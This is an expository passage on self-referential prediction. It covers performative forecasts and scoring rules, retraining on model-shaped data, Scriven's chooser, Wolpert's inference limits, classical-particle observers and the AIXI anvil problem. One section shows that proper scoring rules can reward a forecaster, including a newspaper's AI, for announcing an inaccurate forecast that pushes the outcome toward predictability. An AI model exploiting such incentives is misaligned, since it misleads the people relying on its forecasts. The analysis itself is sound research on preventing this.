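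An accurate forecast must exist if f is continuous, meaning that the true chance never jumps when the forecast changes very slightly. Because f(q) is a probability, the difference f(q) − q can't be negative at q = 0 or positive at q = 1. The difference is also continuous, so it must be zero at some q, and that q is an accurate forecast. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts of several quantities at once. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains that both 1954 papers relied on that theorem, and that Grunberg and Modigliani applied it to a market in which a predicted price changes suppliers' expectations and therefore the price itself.

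Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, objected that real electorates may not respond continuously, since voters may react suddenly when the forecast vote share passes 50% and the predicted winner changes. Suppose that a candidate would normally get 54% of the vote, but 8% of all voters support her only as an underdog and will switch sides if a forecast shows her winning. She then gets 46% if the forecast is above 50% and 54% otherwise, so no forecast comes true. If only 3% of voters behaved like this, a forecast of 51% would be right.

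In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a general model of markets under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless forecasts are restricted to a very narrow class of data.

Even where an accurate forecast exists, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that in the 1954 market model this requires knowing the whole function f, including how far people will believe the forecast. If the public's trust fell by half, the candidate's chance might become 0.3 + 0.25q, and the accurate forecast would be 0.4 instead of 0.6. A forecaster who doesn't know f may still find the accurate forecast by polling voters after each announcement and revising it, but not if the only announcement comes on the eve of the election.

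Palacio-Vera's own model requires less knowledge, because people in it revise their expectations after each mistake. The two main types of people are hermits and trackers. Hermits do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be jammed. Trackers do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. If a significant proportion of people are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much the public believes it. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a correct public forecast may be possible even when a correct private one isn't.

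There can also be several accurate forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers who use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Here f has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. A forecaster who starts at 50% and keeps correcting the forecast will drift down to 10%, while one who starts at 70% will drift up to 90%. Both end up with an accurate forecast, but the bank is much more likely to suffer a run with the second forecaster.

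### When an inaccurate forecast gets the best score

A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster does best on average by announcing the probability he believes. Log loss is proper, and so is quadratic loss, which for an announced probability q is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. But this holds only if the forecast doesn't affect whether the event happens. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes this, and that John McCarthy stated the assumption explicitly in 1956.

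In the election example, the expected quadratic loss is

f(q)(1 − q)² + (1 − f(q))q² = 0.3 − 0.1q

The accurate forecast of 0.6 therefore loses 0.24, while a forecast of 1 loses only 0.2. Announcing certain victory raises the candidate's true chance to 0.8, so the forecast of 1 is 20 percentage points too high but still gets the best possible score.

The reason becomes clear if we write the same expected loss as a sum:

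(q − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q))

The first term measures how far the forecast is from the true chance. The second measures how uncertain the event is to someone who knows that chance. For a forecast of 0.6 the terms are 0 and 0.24, and for a forecast of 1 they are 0.04 and 0.16. The forecaster gains more by making the election predictable than he loses by exaggerating. Log loss would stop him from announcing certainty, since his loss would be infinite if the candidate were defeated. But his best announcement would still be too high, at about 0.82, which would give the candidate a true chance of about 0.71.

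Oesterheld and colleagues show that this is the normal situation. For every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only the true belief gets the best expected score), they construct an f with a single fixed point that is not the best-scoring forecast. They also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a randomly drawn smooth f has zero probability of having an accurate best-scoring forecast strictly between the extremes. A small change to the election forecast shows why. Moving it from 0.6 to 0.61 raises the true chance to 0.605. The squared error adds only 0.000025 to the loss, while the remaining uncertainty falls by 0.001025, so the forecaster scores better by moving away from the accurate forecast. The exceptions are cases where a small change to the accurate forecast would not affect the true chance, or where a small change in the true chance would not make the event easier to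 predict.

Under quadratic loss, the best-scoring forecast of a yes-or-no event differs from the true chance by at most L/2, where L is the most the true chance can move per unit of change in the forecast. If L is 0.5, the forecast can be off by up to 25 percentage points. In simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues, the worst cases reached the L/2 limit for values of L up to 0.5.

They also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, using 1,000 randomly generated linear functions, of which 948 gave a result within two minutes. The best-scoring forecast differed from the true probabilities by 0.100 on average, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors, and by more than 0.138 in a quarter of cases. These are toy functions, so we can't infer from them how inaccurate forecasts of actual banks or elections would be, but the results do show that large errors can occur without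 a specially designed example.

Changing the scoring rule can limit exaggeration. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no events, if L has a known limit, some proper rule will keep the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as one likes. However, their rules make the stakes rise exponentially with the forecast probability, and they prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this drawback. To keep the error within one percentage point when L is 0.5, accuracy near two thirds has to matter about 65 times as much as accuracy near one half. This ratio grows exponentially with stronger influence or a smaller allowed error, so a human expert might get millions of dollars for a forecast near two thirds but only cents for one near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan,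 2022) offers a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model that includes audits, but it covers only yes-or-no events and particular forms of influence.

Another approach is to stop rewarding the forecaster for changing the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues propose holding the outcome's probability fixed at its current value, choosing the best forecast for that probability, and then repeating the process. If the forecast stops changing, it is accurate. In the bank example, whether the forecast ends at 10% or 90% then depends on the starting point rather than on the forecaster's preference for an easily predicted bank. A prediction market with small traders can have a similar effect, because no single trader has much influence on the event.

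### Retraining a model on data it has shaped

Many organizations already use such a procedure without having forecasts of this kind in mind. They train a model, use it, collect new data and train it again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when the model has influenced the new data. In one example, a bank estimates that an applicant has a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

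Let θ be a model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that results from using the model. A model θ is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower expected loss on D(θ), so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest expected loss when each model is judged on the data that results from its own use. In the election example, 0.6 is stable and, under quadratic loss, 1 is optimal.

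Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The number ε measures how strongly the model affects the data. Moving θ by some distance moves the distribution by at most ε times that distance. The minimum curvature of the loss is γ, which determines how steeply the loss must rise as the model moves away from its best value. The number β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. For quadratic loss with a single forecast probability, γ and β are both 2, so ε has to be below 1. In the election example ε is 0.5, which is why each correction halved the error.

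If instead f(q) = 1 − q, then ε is 1 and the condition fails. A forecast of 0.5 is still accurate, but a forecaster who starts at 0.3 will alternate between 0.3 and 0.7 forever. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can also fail to converge if the loss is not strongly curved, however weak the influence. With one linear loss, retraining alternates between 1 and −1 even though 0 is stable.

They also prove that stable and optimal models are close when the influence is weak and the loss is strongly curved. One of their examples has two equally common types of people. Suppose that, without the forecast's influence, the event has a 70% chance for the first type and 30% for the second, and that forecasts are slightly self-fulfilling, with ε = 0.1. The stable model forecasts about 72% and 28%, both accurate. The optimal model forecasts 75% and 25%, but the true chances are then 72.5% and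 27.5%.

*Performative Prediction* (2023), a later survey, reports similar convergence results for several organizations that retrain at the same time, and for models trained partly on text or images from earlier models. Retraining converges in the second case if the proportion of generated data is small enough. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes that repeated training on generated text can otherwise degenerate, which has led to concern about "model collapse".

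These results don't show how strong the influence is in real cases. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study by Vincent Pons and Clémence Tricaud of 22,557 French parliamentary and local elections. Many French elections have two rounds, so voters know the first-round ranking when they vote again. If the top two candidates finish the first round a few votes apart, they have almost equal support, so a consistent gap between first- and second-placed candidates in the second round is evidence that the ranking itself matters. Pons and Tricaud found that rankings affected both strategic decisions and bandwagon voting, and that these effects were as common and as strong in recent elections as decades earlier. A first-round ranking is a result rather than a forecast, so the study is only indirect evidence about polls.

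In the United States, some media organizations have agreed to withhold exit polls and winner declarations for East Coast states until voting ends on the West Coast. This keeps the forecasts from influencing West Coast voters, instead of adjusting the forecasts to account for that influence.

### A machine that does the opposite

A simple version of Putnam's device is a lamp with a card reader. Someone writes "on" or "off" on a card to forecast the lamp's state a minute later, and the lamp then switches to the opposite state. No definite forecast on the card can be right, although anyone who understands the wiring can predict what the lamp will do after each card.

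Announcing a probability may not help, as Putnam showed. Perdomo and colleagues add a case in which the outcome is 0 if the forecast is one half or more and 1 if it is lower. No forecast is stable in this case, and retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever. The jump at one half violates the continuity condition, as Scriven's underdog voters did.

The forecaster can do better by choosing the forecast at random. Suppose he announces 0.49 or 0.51, each with probability one half. The outcome is then 1 half the time, which matches his average forecast, and anyone who groups similar forecasts together will see that events with a forecast of about 50% happen about half the time. Perdomo proves that, without any continuity condition, a forecaster can always find randomized forecasts that pass a chosen collection of such tests to within a small error. The reflective oracle described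 earlier also avoids contradiction by giving random answers. However, anyone who reads the cards can still easily predict the lamp's behaviour, because a test that separates the two forecasts will show that the outcome is always 1 after 0.49 and always 0 after 0.51.

Perdomo also shows that forecasts can pass every test of this kind and still be useless. Suppose an event has whatever chance the forecaster announces, so f(q) = q. A forecaster who always announces 50% is perfectly calibrated, meaning that the event happens as often as he forecasts. But his forecasts are the same whether or not the event happens, and his expected quadratic loss is 0.25, the highest possible here. Always announcing 0 or always announcing 1 would be just as well calibrated and have no loss.

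### Scriven's chooser and the limits on calculation

The obvious way to predict the lamp is to keep the card away from it, but Scriven argued that keeping a forecast secret is not always enough. He imagined a chooser who cares more about falsifying the predictor's forecast than about which option they take. The chooser has all the information the predictor is using and can work out what follows from it before choosing. If that information implies that the chooser will take option A, the chooser will work this out and take another option. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or none.

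The predictor can't succeed by working out a prediction and then reversing it, because the chooser duplicates the whole calculation, including any reversals, and contradicts the result. Lewis and Richardson answered this common first response in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966). If the choice is repeated, predicting percentages doesn't help either, since the chooser can change the percentages too. A third person watching both might predict the choice, but only if the chooser lacks that person's information or doesn't care about proving that person wrong. With n options, a chooser can always contradict n − 1 predictors at once by taking an option that none of them named.

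Scriven proposed an experiment to show that people can do the opposite of what someone predicts. A predictor announces a guess about whether a subject will turn his head left or right, and the subject turns the other way. Each guess has a one-half chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have announced, so after ten trials the chance that no guess matched is 1 in 1,024. The experiment is good evidence that the subject can defy an announced prediction, but it does not show that he could have worked out a prediction kept secret from him.

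Scriven added that a programmer could easily give a computer the same motive. He concluded that even in a deterministic world, where earlier events fix everything later, some behaviour is impossible to predict from inside that world. We could still explain it afterwards, and he thought we should take determinism to imply only that.

Lewis and Richardson replied that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations. The predictor needs enough computing time to work out what the chooser will do, including the chooser's own calculations, and the chooser needs enough time to duplicate the predictor's. Lewis and Richardson called the assumption that both can finish the Compatibility Premise, and saw no reason to accept it.

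As a rough illustration, suppose each side has to follow the other's calculation to the end and then take one more step. A predictor with 1,000,001 steps can predict a chooser with 1,000,000, but a chooser with 1,000,002 can defeat that predictor. They can't both finish, because each would need more steps than the other. If only the predictor finishes, the prediction is right, because the chooser never learns what to contradict. If only the chooser finishes, the predictor has to guess.

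So for every predictor there can be a chooser who is too fast for it, but it doesn't follow that a single chooser could defeat every predictor. Scriven needs the second claim to show that some behaviour is unpredictable in principle. One could try to rescue his argument by letting the chooser calculate for as long as necessary before acting. Lewis and Richardson answer that the predictor could then have unlimited time too. Unless the Compatibility Premise is true, neither the predictor nor the chooser would ever stop calculating, and Lewis and Richardson deny that anyone could calculate endlessly even in principle.

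Extra computing time can therefore make the secret prediction succeed, but not the prediction on the card. The lamp reads the card instead of duplicating the predictor's calculation, and reading takes hardly any time however long the predictor spent writing it. Lewis and Richardson accept that a suitably motivated person will falsify an announced prediction. They object only to the claim that keeping the prediction secret makes no difference.

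### What no device can infer

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, proves a more general limit that doesn't involve computing time. Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe, each covering the whole of space and time. An *inference device* is a pair of functions on U:

- X(u), the setup, is how someone has prepared the device in history u, for example by asking it a certain question
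- Y(u), the conclusion, is the device's answer in history u, either yes or no

The device must answer yes in some histories and no in others. A fact about the world, such as the state of the sky at noon, is also a function Γ(u) on U. The device *infers* Γ if, for every possible value of Γ, there is a setup such that, in every history with that setup, the device answers yes exactly when Γ has that value.

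Wolpert's smallest example has only three histories. With the sky as the fact to infer, it looks like this:

| History | Question (X) | Answer (Y) | Sky at noon (Γ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | Is it cloudy? | Yes | Cloudy |
| b | Is it clear? | No | Cloudy |
| c | Is it cloudy? | No | Clear |

The device infers the state of the sky because it answers each question correctly in every history where someone asks it. This definition is very easy to satisfy. The second question only comes up when the sky is cloudy, so the device could get it right by always answering no. The device can also reach its answers by any method, and they may be right by accident. This makes the impossibility results stronger, since a device that fails such an easy test would also fail a stricter one.

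The first result is that for every device there is something it can't infer. The proof takes the device's own answer as the fact to infer, so that Γ = Y. To infer this, the device would need a setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is your answer no?" If it answers yes, it is wrong because its answer isn't no. If it answers no, it is wrong because its answer is no. So no setup can guarantee a correct answer.

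The same argument applies to statements about the future. Suppose a predictor is asked before noon whether the universe at noon will be one that developed from a state in which the predictor answered no. In a deterministic universe this is a definite fact about noon, but the predictor can't answer correctly. Pierre-Simon Laplace had imagined an intellect that knows all forces and positions, and to which nothing is uncertain. Wolpert concludes that even a deterministic universe couldn't contain an intellect that reliably predicts everything about the universe's future.

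Faster computing doesn't help, because the proof doesn't depend on how long the device takes to answer or how it produces the answer. The result would hold even if the device could solve problems no computer program can solve or send signals faster than light. It would also hold in a finite universe with only classical physics and no chaos. Even if the device answered after the event, or had the correct value written into its program, its final answer would not be guaranteed to be correct. Adding a second device for the questions the first gets wrong, and an overseer to choose between them, doesn't help either, because together they form a single device that gives a single answer, and the proof applies to that answer.

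The second result concerns two devices, Alice and Bob. They are *distinguishable* if every setup of one is possible together with every setup of the other. Wolpert proves that two distinguishable devices can't both infer each other's answers. Suppose they could. Then some setup of Bob would make his answer always the same as Alice's, because he would correctly answer "Is Alice's answer yes?" Some setup of Alice would make her answer always the opposite of Bob's, because she would correctly answer "Is Bob's answer no?" Since the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both setups. In that history their answers would have to be both the same and different, which is impossible. In any group of devices that are all distinguishable from each other, at most one can infer all the others.

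The same reasoning applies to Scriven's predictor and chooser. If their setups are independent, they can't both succeed, however fast either computes. This conclusion agrees with Lewis and Richardson's rejection of the Compatibility Premise but doesn't rely on counting steps. Wolpert allows that two devices may be able to infer each other if their setups are not independent.

Wolpert's theorems concern only whether some setup guarantees a correct answer. A fact that one device can't infer may be easy for another, just as someone standing beside the lamp can predict it from the card. A device can also be right when its answer influences the event. Wolpert rejects an older claim that a prediction about a person's future can't account for the effect of that person learning it, and points out that engineers handle such effects in adaptive control. The election forecast of 0.6 also accounts for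 its own effect. The theorems hold whatever the laws of physics are, but particular laws can impose further limits, as they do on observers made of classical particles.

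## Observers made of classical particles

Wolpert's limits hold under any laws of physics. To find out what particular laws add, we have to choose some laws and build an observer that obeys them. Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves (2024) did this in *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws*, using *nomic toy theory*, a simple version of classical mechanics ("nomic" means "to do with laws"). The observer and the object both consist of particles that follow the same deterministic laws. Every quantity has an exact value at every moment, but the observer they studied can't learn the exact state of another system. They call such a limit an *epistemic horizon*.

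Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026), in *The View from Within*, extended the theory to other kinds of observer. Some can learn nothing, while others face no limit.

### Positions, momenta and permitted changes

A particle that moves along a line has a position q and a momentum p, which is its mass times its velocity. In classical mechanics, the positions and momenta of all particles at one moment, together with the laws, determine the whole future. The exact state of n particles is therefore a list of 2n numbers.

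In nomic toy theory, each new position or momentum in this list must be a sum of multiples of the old ones, possibly plus a constant. A new position can be q + 2p, for example, but not q². A freely drifting particle satisfies this rule because its new position is its old one plus a multiple of its momentum. A weight on an ideal spring also satisfies it.

The changes must also preserve the *Poisson bracket*, a number that classical mechanics assigns to each pair of quantities. For a single particle,

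{aq + bp, cq + dp} = ad − bc

so the bracket of position and momentum is 1. For several particles, one works out ad − bc for each particle and adds the results. The position of one particle and the momentum of another have bracket 0. So do the distance between two particles, q₁ − q₂, and their total momentum, p₁ + p₂, because the two particles contribute 1 and −1.

To check a proposed change, one writes the new quantities in terms of the old ones and computes their brackets. A particle's new position and momentum must still have bracket 1, and quantities of different particles must still have bracket 0. An interaction can halve a particle's position if it also doubles the momentum, since {q/2, 2p} = 1. It can't halve both, because the bracket would then be 1/4.

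Two quantities are *compatible* if their bracket is 0. For n particles, which are described by 2n numbers, at most n independent quantities can all be compatible with each other. For a single particle, that means one quantity, such as its position, its momentum or the sum of the two.

### One measurement on one particle

The simplest observer is a single particle that serves as a pointer, with position x and momentum y. The observer can read x, like the position of a needle on a dial, but not y. To measure the position of an object, Fankhauser and colleagues let the pointer and the object interact as follows:

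| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pointer's position | x | x + q |
| Pointer's momentum | y | y |
| Object's position | q | q |
| Object's momentum | p | p − y |

Suppose the pointer starts at position 0 with momentum 2, and the object is at position 3 with momentum 8. After the interaction the pointer is at 3, so the observer reads off the object's position correctly. The observer has to know that the pointer started at 0, because otherwise it could learn nothing about the object from a final position of 3.

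The interaction has also changed the object's momentum from 8 to 6. The observer doesn't know the size of this change, because it doesn't know the pointer's momentum. If that momentum had been 7 instead of 2, the pointer would still have ended at 3, but the object's momentum would have dropped to 1.

A gentler interaction can't avoid the disturbance. If the interaction added the object's position q to the pointer's position x and left the object's momentum p alone, the pointer's new position and the object's momentum would have the Poisson bracket {x + q, p} = 1. That bracket has to be 0 because the two variables belong to different particles. Subtracting the pointer's momentum y from p makes it 0, since {x, −y} = −1.

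The observer here can't correct for its effect on what it measures, because each disturbance depends on a number it doesn't know. A program, by contrast, can vary its workload to estimate how much its processor warms a thermometer, and then correct for the warming. Fankhauser and colleagues point out that textbooks assume the apparatus's initial momentum is known when they claim, as they often do, that classical measurements can be perfectly precise.

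Perhaps the observer could measure the momentum first, with another pointer. In that interaction the pointer records the object's momentum, and the object's position shifts by the pointer's momentum. Suppose the first pointer has momentum 2 and measures the object's momentum, and then a second pointer with momentum 1 measures its position. Both pointers start at position 0.

| | Object's position | Object's momentum | What the observer knows at the end |
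| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before both measurements | 3 | 8 | Momentum |
| Between them | 5 | 8 | Both |
| After both | 5 | 7 | Position |

The pointers read 8 and 5. The observer can work out the object's exact state between the two measurements from these readings, but only once that moment has passed. It doesn't know the object's initial position or its current momentum. A model that ignored the disturbance would put the object at position 5 with momentum 8 throughout, and would be wrong about both the past and the present.

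The observer could also try to measure the first pointer's momentum in advance and subtract the disturbance. This requires a third pointer, whose unknown momentum shifts the first pointer's position. The first pointer then no longer starts from a known position, so its reading no longer reveals the object's momentum. Using a fourth pointer to measure the third pointer's momentum would disturb the third pointer's position in the same way.

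Fankhauser and colleagues consider an observer that reads only its own positions, and starts with those positions known but its momenta unknown. They prove that no interaction lets it learn several quantities about an object's earlier state together unless the quantities are all compatible. For example, it can learn the position or the momentum of one particle, but not both. For a pair of particles, it can learn both the distance between them and their total momentum.

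### Records, ready states and kinds of learning

Gonda and colleagues describe an observer by two choices. Its *manifest variable* is the part of its physical state that serves as its record. If two states of the observer have the same value of the manifest variable, they count as the same record. Its *ready state* is whatever is fixed beforehand about the particles it brings to the interaction. They consider three options for each:

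- **Trivial.** The record is always the same whatever happens, or nothing is fixed beforehand.
- **Poisson.** The record consists of half of the observer's numbers, all compatible with each other, such as all its positions. For a ready state, the fixed quantities must be compatible, so they cover at most half of the numbers.
- **Complete.** The record is the observer's exact state, or the exact starting state is fixed.

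The pointer has a Poisson manifest variable and a Poisson ready state. An observer with a complete manifest variable can be said to have complete self-knowledge.

What an observer can learn about an object also depends on which time it is asking about. *Retrodiction* means using the record to infer the object's state before the interaction, and *prediction* means using it to infer the state afterwards. A measurement is *repeatable* if a second observer who repeats it immediately gets the same answer. The pointer's measurement of position is repeatable, because the object is still at 3 when the next pointer arrives.

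Three manifest variables, three ready states and three kinds of learning make 27 cases. In the nine cases with a trivial manifest variable, the observer learns nothing, since its record never changes. The table gives the other 18. "Total" means that the observer can learn nothing, and "half" means that it can learn only compatible quantities, which make up at most half of a full description. "No limit" means that it can learn the object's exact state.

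| Fixed beforehand | In the record | Retrodiction | Prediction | Repeatable measurement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Half | Half | Total | Total |
| Nothing | Everything | No limit | Total | Total |
| Half | Half | Half | Half | Half |
| Half | Everything | No limit | No limit | Half |
| Everything | Half | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Everything | Everything | No limit | No limit | No limit |

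Prediction is impossible if nothing is fixed beforehand, and a version of the theory with finitely many states shows why. Suppose every position and momentum can take only three values. The object and a one-particle observer then have nine possible states each, which makes 81 combinations. A reversible interaction only rearranges these combinations, so if all 81 were possible before, all 81 are possible afterwards. The object may therefore be in any of its nine states, whatever the record is. Gonda and colleagues note that this result holds in any theory with reversible dynamics, so it doesn't depend on positions, momenta or brackets.

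### Learning the past by swapping

Retrodiction is possible even if nothing is fixed beforehand. The observer's particle and the object exchange states. If the object was at position 3 with momentum 8, the observer's particle now has position 3 and momentum 8. An observer with complete self-knowledge can read both numbers, so it knows exactly what state the object was in. If its record contains only positions, it learns only the object's position.

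The swap works whatever state the observer's particle was in, because that state ends up in the object. But it removes the information from the object, so a second observer who swaps with the same object will find the first observer's old state and learn nothing about the object's original state.

Retrodiction is easier than prediction because the information only has to be in the record afterwards, whereas prediction requires it to be in both the record and the object.

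### Complete self-knowledge and a limit that remains

In 2024 Fankhauser and colleagues wrote that an observer with direct access to its own exact state could break the limit. The table shows that this is true for retrodiction and prediction, but not for repeatable measurement if the ready state is only half fixed. Gonda and colleagues consider this arguably the most important result of their paper.

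Such an observer can learn an object's position and momentum both before and after an interaction. Suppose it brings two particles to the interaction, knowing only that they are at the same position and have opposite momenta. It is allowed to know this because q₁ − q₂ and p₁ + p₂ are compatible. Suppose also that both particles are at position 4, with momenta 6 and −6. The observer swaps the states of the object and the first particle, then reads the states of both its particles. The first particle now has the object's old state, position 3 and momentum 8. The second is at position 4 with momentum −6, so the observer infers that the object is now at position 4 with momentum 6.

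The observer now knows the object's exact state before and after the interaction, but the two states differ. If another observer repeats the procedure with a new pair of particles, it will find that the object was at 4 with momentum 6, so the measurement isn't repeatable.

We can use the bracket to see why no other interaction would do better. Suppose that a repeatable measurement revealed both the position and the momentum of the object. Some quantity in the record would then have the form q + f, and the object's momentum afterwards would be p + g, where f and g come from the observer's particles before the interaction. Both f and g must have values that are fixed beforehand. If f could vary, the record wouldn't reveal q, and if g could vary, a repeat of the measurement wouldn't always find the same momentum. The record and the object are separate systems after the interaction, so

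{q + f, p + g} = 1 + {f, g} = 0

and {f, g} has to be −1. But a Poisson ready state fixes only compatible quantities, for which {f, g} is 0. The observer's complete knowledge of its own state afterwards doesn't help, because f and g depend on its state before the interaction.

A complete ready state removes this obstacle because it fixes even incompatible quantities. Suppose two pointers both start at position 0 with momentum 0. The first measures the object's position and reads 3, leaving the object's momentum unchanged. The second measures the momentum and reads 8, leaving the position unchanged. The observer has learned both numbers, and anyone who repeats the measurements will get the same results.

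This works even though the record consists only of the pointers' positions. The observer needs two particles to record the two numbers that describe one particle, so it must have at least twice as many particles as the object. Gonda and colleagues point out that the observer can therefore learn everything about a small enough object, although its record never specifies the observer's own exact state.

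If the ready state is only half fixed, an observer with complete self-knowledge can predict the object's exact state but can't choose it. In the example with two particles, the object ended up at 4 with momentum 6 because the first particle happened to be in that state. The observer could instead swap the object with a particle it knows is at position 0. It would then know the object's new position without looking at its record, but nothing about the new momentum.

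### Where ready states come from

The limits depend heavily on the ready state. For observers with a half or complete record, the ready state alone determines what they can learn by repeatable measurement, and a complete ready state removes every limit in the table. So it matters why observers should have half-fixed ready states rather than complete ones.

The 2024 paper argued that the pointer's starting position could be known because the observer can read it and choose to measure only if the pointer happens to be in the right place. Gonda and colleagues withdraw this argument. The procedure would rarely succeed for an observer with many positions to get right, and making an interaction depend on the pointer's position can produce a change that the theory doesn't allow.

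Gonda and colleagues also show that no permitted interaction can make a ready state more definite. An observer therefore can't prepare its own pointer from scratch, and any initial information has to come from outside the theory. The universe may have begun in a very orderly state, or living things may use a reliable supply of energy such as sunlight. They treat the ready state as a working hypothesis, which an observer may support by induction but can't prove. Everything the observer learns from a measurement depends on that hypothesis being true.

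Being part of a deterministic world isn't enough to produce the half limit, because a world with the same laws and completely fixed ready states wouldn't have it. Nothing in the theory makes a half-fixed ready state more natural than a completely fixed one.

The laws are also restricted, because the proofs by Fankhauser and colleagues cover only linear changes. For more complicated forces, such as gravity between planets, the theory can describe small deviations from a given motion, but not the whole motion. Fankhauser and colleagues write that their analysis implies an epistemic horizon in classical mechanics, provided that observers can directly read only half of their own state. The result shows that such a limit can arise in a classical world, but not that it arises in every classical system.

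### Spekkens's toy theory and quantum mechanics

The half limit was already known in another form. In 2004 the physicist Robert Spekkens proposed a toy theory based on the *knowledge-balance principle*, under which someone who knows as much as possible about a system's state knows exactly as much as they don't know. Szangolies (2018), in *Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, explains the principle with the theory's smallest system, which has four possible states. We can think of each state as a position of 0 or 1 combined with a momentum of 0 or 1. Someone can know the position, the momentum, or whether the two are equal, but never more than one of these.

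If someone knows that the position is 0 and then measures the momentum and gets 0, the measurement must disturb the position, so that it may now be 0 or 1. Otherwise they would know the exact state, which the principle forbids. This simple rule produces counterparts of several quantum effects, including teleportation and the impossibility of copying an unknown state.

Spekkens assumed his principle without explaining how a physical observer would come to be limited in this way. Nomic toy theory has the same states and reversible changes as his theory, but Fankhauser and colleagues derive the restriction from how observers interact with objects. Their pointer observers can know exactly what Spekkens's principle allows. The derivation therefore explains a limit that Spekkens assumed, although the 2026 paper shows that it requires its own assumptions about records and ready states.

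The match with quantum theory is only partial. Spekkens's theory reproduces the stabiliser part of quantum theory, which covers a restricted set of states and measurements. In nomic toy theory, every quantity has a definite value that a measurement could reveal, whichever other quantities are measured with it. Full quantum theory rules out such values, a feature known as *contextuality*. Fankhauser and colleagues leave open whether their limit can be restated as a numerical trade-off like Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, in which a more precise position means a less precise momentum.

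Szangolies tries to derive such limits from self-reference instead. Suppose that for every yes-or-no measurement, some program computes its result for each state of a system. One can then define a new measurement that gives the opposite of the first program's answer for the first state, the opposite of the second program's answer for the second state, and so on, much as Putnam's device contradicts each forecast. None of these programs computes the new measurement. Szangolies concludes that some results can't be computed from any description of the system, and that measuring must sometimes change the system's state. He then argues that computation can locate a system among its possible states only to a finite accuracy. The argument doesn't depend on particular forces, but it assumes that every set of states corresponds to a measurement someone could make. One could reject that assumption and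 conclude that nobody can carry out the new measurement, so measuring needn't disturb anything. The pointer's limit doesn't depend on computability, and it specifies how much the observer can know, whereas Szangolies says only that the accuracy is finite.

### What the observer already knows

Gonda and colleagues assume that the observer in nomic toy theory knows from the start which systems its measurement involves, how they interact and which starting states are possible. They call this *non-empirical knowledge*, and it doesn't have to be stored in the record.

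An observer must know which interaction took place to infer the object's position from the pointer's reading. A reading of 3 would mean that the object was at 3 if the interaction added the object's position to the pointer, but at 1.5 if it added twice that position.

A real reasoner would have to learn how its instruments work, presumably from earlier measurements, which would themselves depend on background knowledge. The theory also leaves out how the observer chooses a measurement, and it covers only one observer at a time. It therefore doesn't explain how an embedded reasoner learns the laws of its world. Its limits still apply to such a reasoner, because an observer that starts with less background knowledge can't learn more from the same interaction.

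## A predictor that can destroy itself

In nomic toy theory, the observer may disturb what it measures, but it always survives to read its pointer. A real reasoner might not survive. Suppose a robot presses a button to find out what the button does, and this sets off a bomb under the robot. The explosion is a causal effect of the robot's act, but it also creates a selection effect, because it leaves no robot to record the result. The robot's records can only ever contain buttons that didn't destroy it, so it has to learn to predict what its acts will do from records that leave out the worst results.

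### The anvil problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute use AIXI to illustrate the problem. In their example, somebody builds AIXI on impossibly powerful hardware and rewards it for scientific discoveries. It does so well that its builders let it design its own experiments. It then picks up an anvil and drops it on its own hardware to see what happens.

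Bensinger explains this by the way AIXI weighs programs. Suppose two programs fit all of AIXI's inputs so far. The first would keep printing inputs after the anvil lands, and the second would stop when the anvil fills the camera's view. The second program needs an extra instruction to do this. If that instruction takes 20 bits, the second program starts with about a millionth of the first one's weight. The two programs make the same predictions until the impact, so no earlier data can change this ratio. Normally a wrong program soon makes mistakes that outweigh its initial advantage, but the first program makes no mistake until the impact, when the agent stops learning.

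*The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between Bensinger and an imaginary defender of AIXI, rejects the proposal to add a special output for death that must continue forever once it appears. Bensinger argues that a program that prints the past inputs and then "death" is always longer than some program that prints the same inputs and then more of the same. "Always" is too strong, because the length of an instruction depends on the universal computer, and one could choose a computer on which the instruction for stopping is short. But without such a choice, AIXI has no reason to favour a stopping rule it has never seen in use.

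The imaginary defender offers the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, which a short program might well continue with 2, 0, 0, 0 and so on. Bensinger accepts that AIXI could predict endless zeros here. But he replies that, unlike this countdown, an agent's inputs before it jumps off a cliff will be a long, complicated history in which every run of zeros has eventually ended. He compares AIXI to someone who keeps getting burned and cut while making toast, and who may expect another injury at the next attempt but not the end of the universe.

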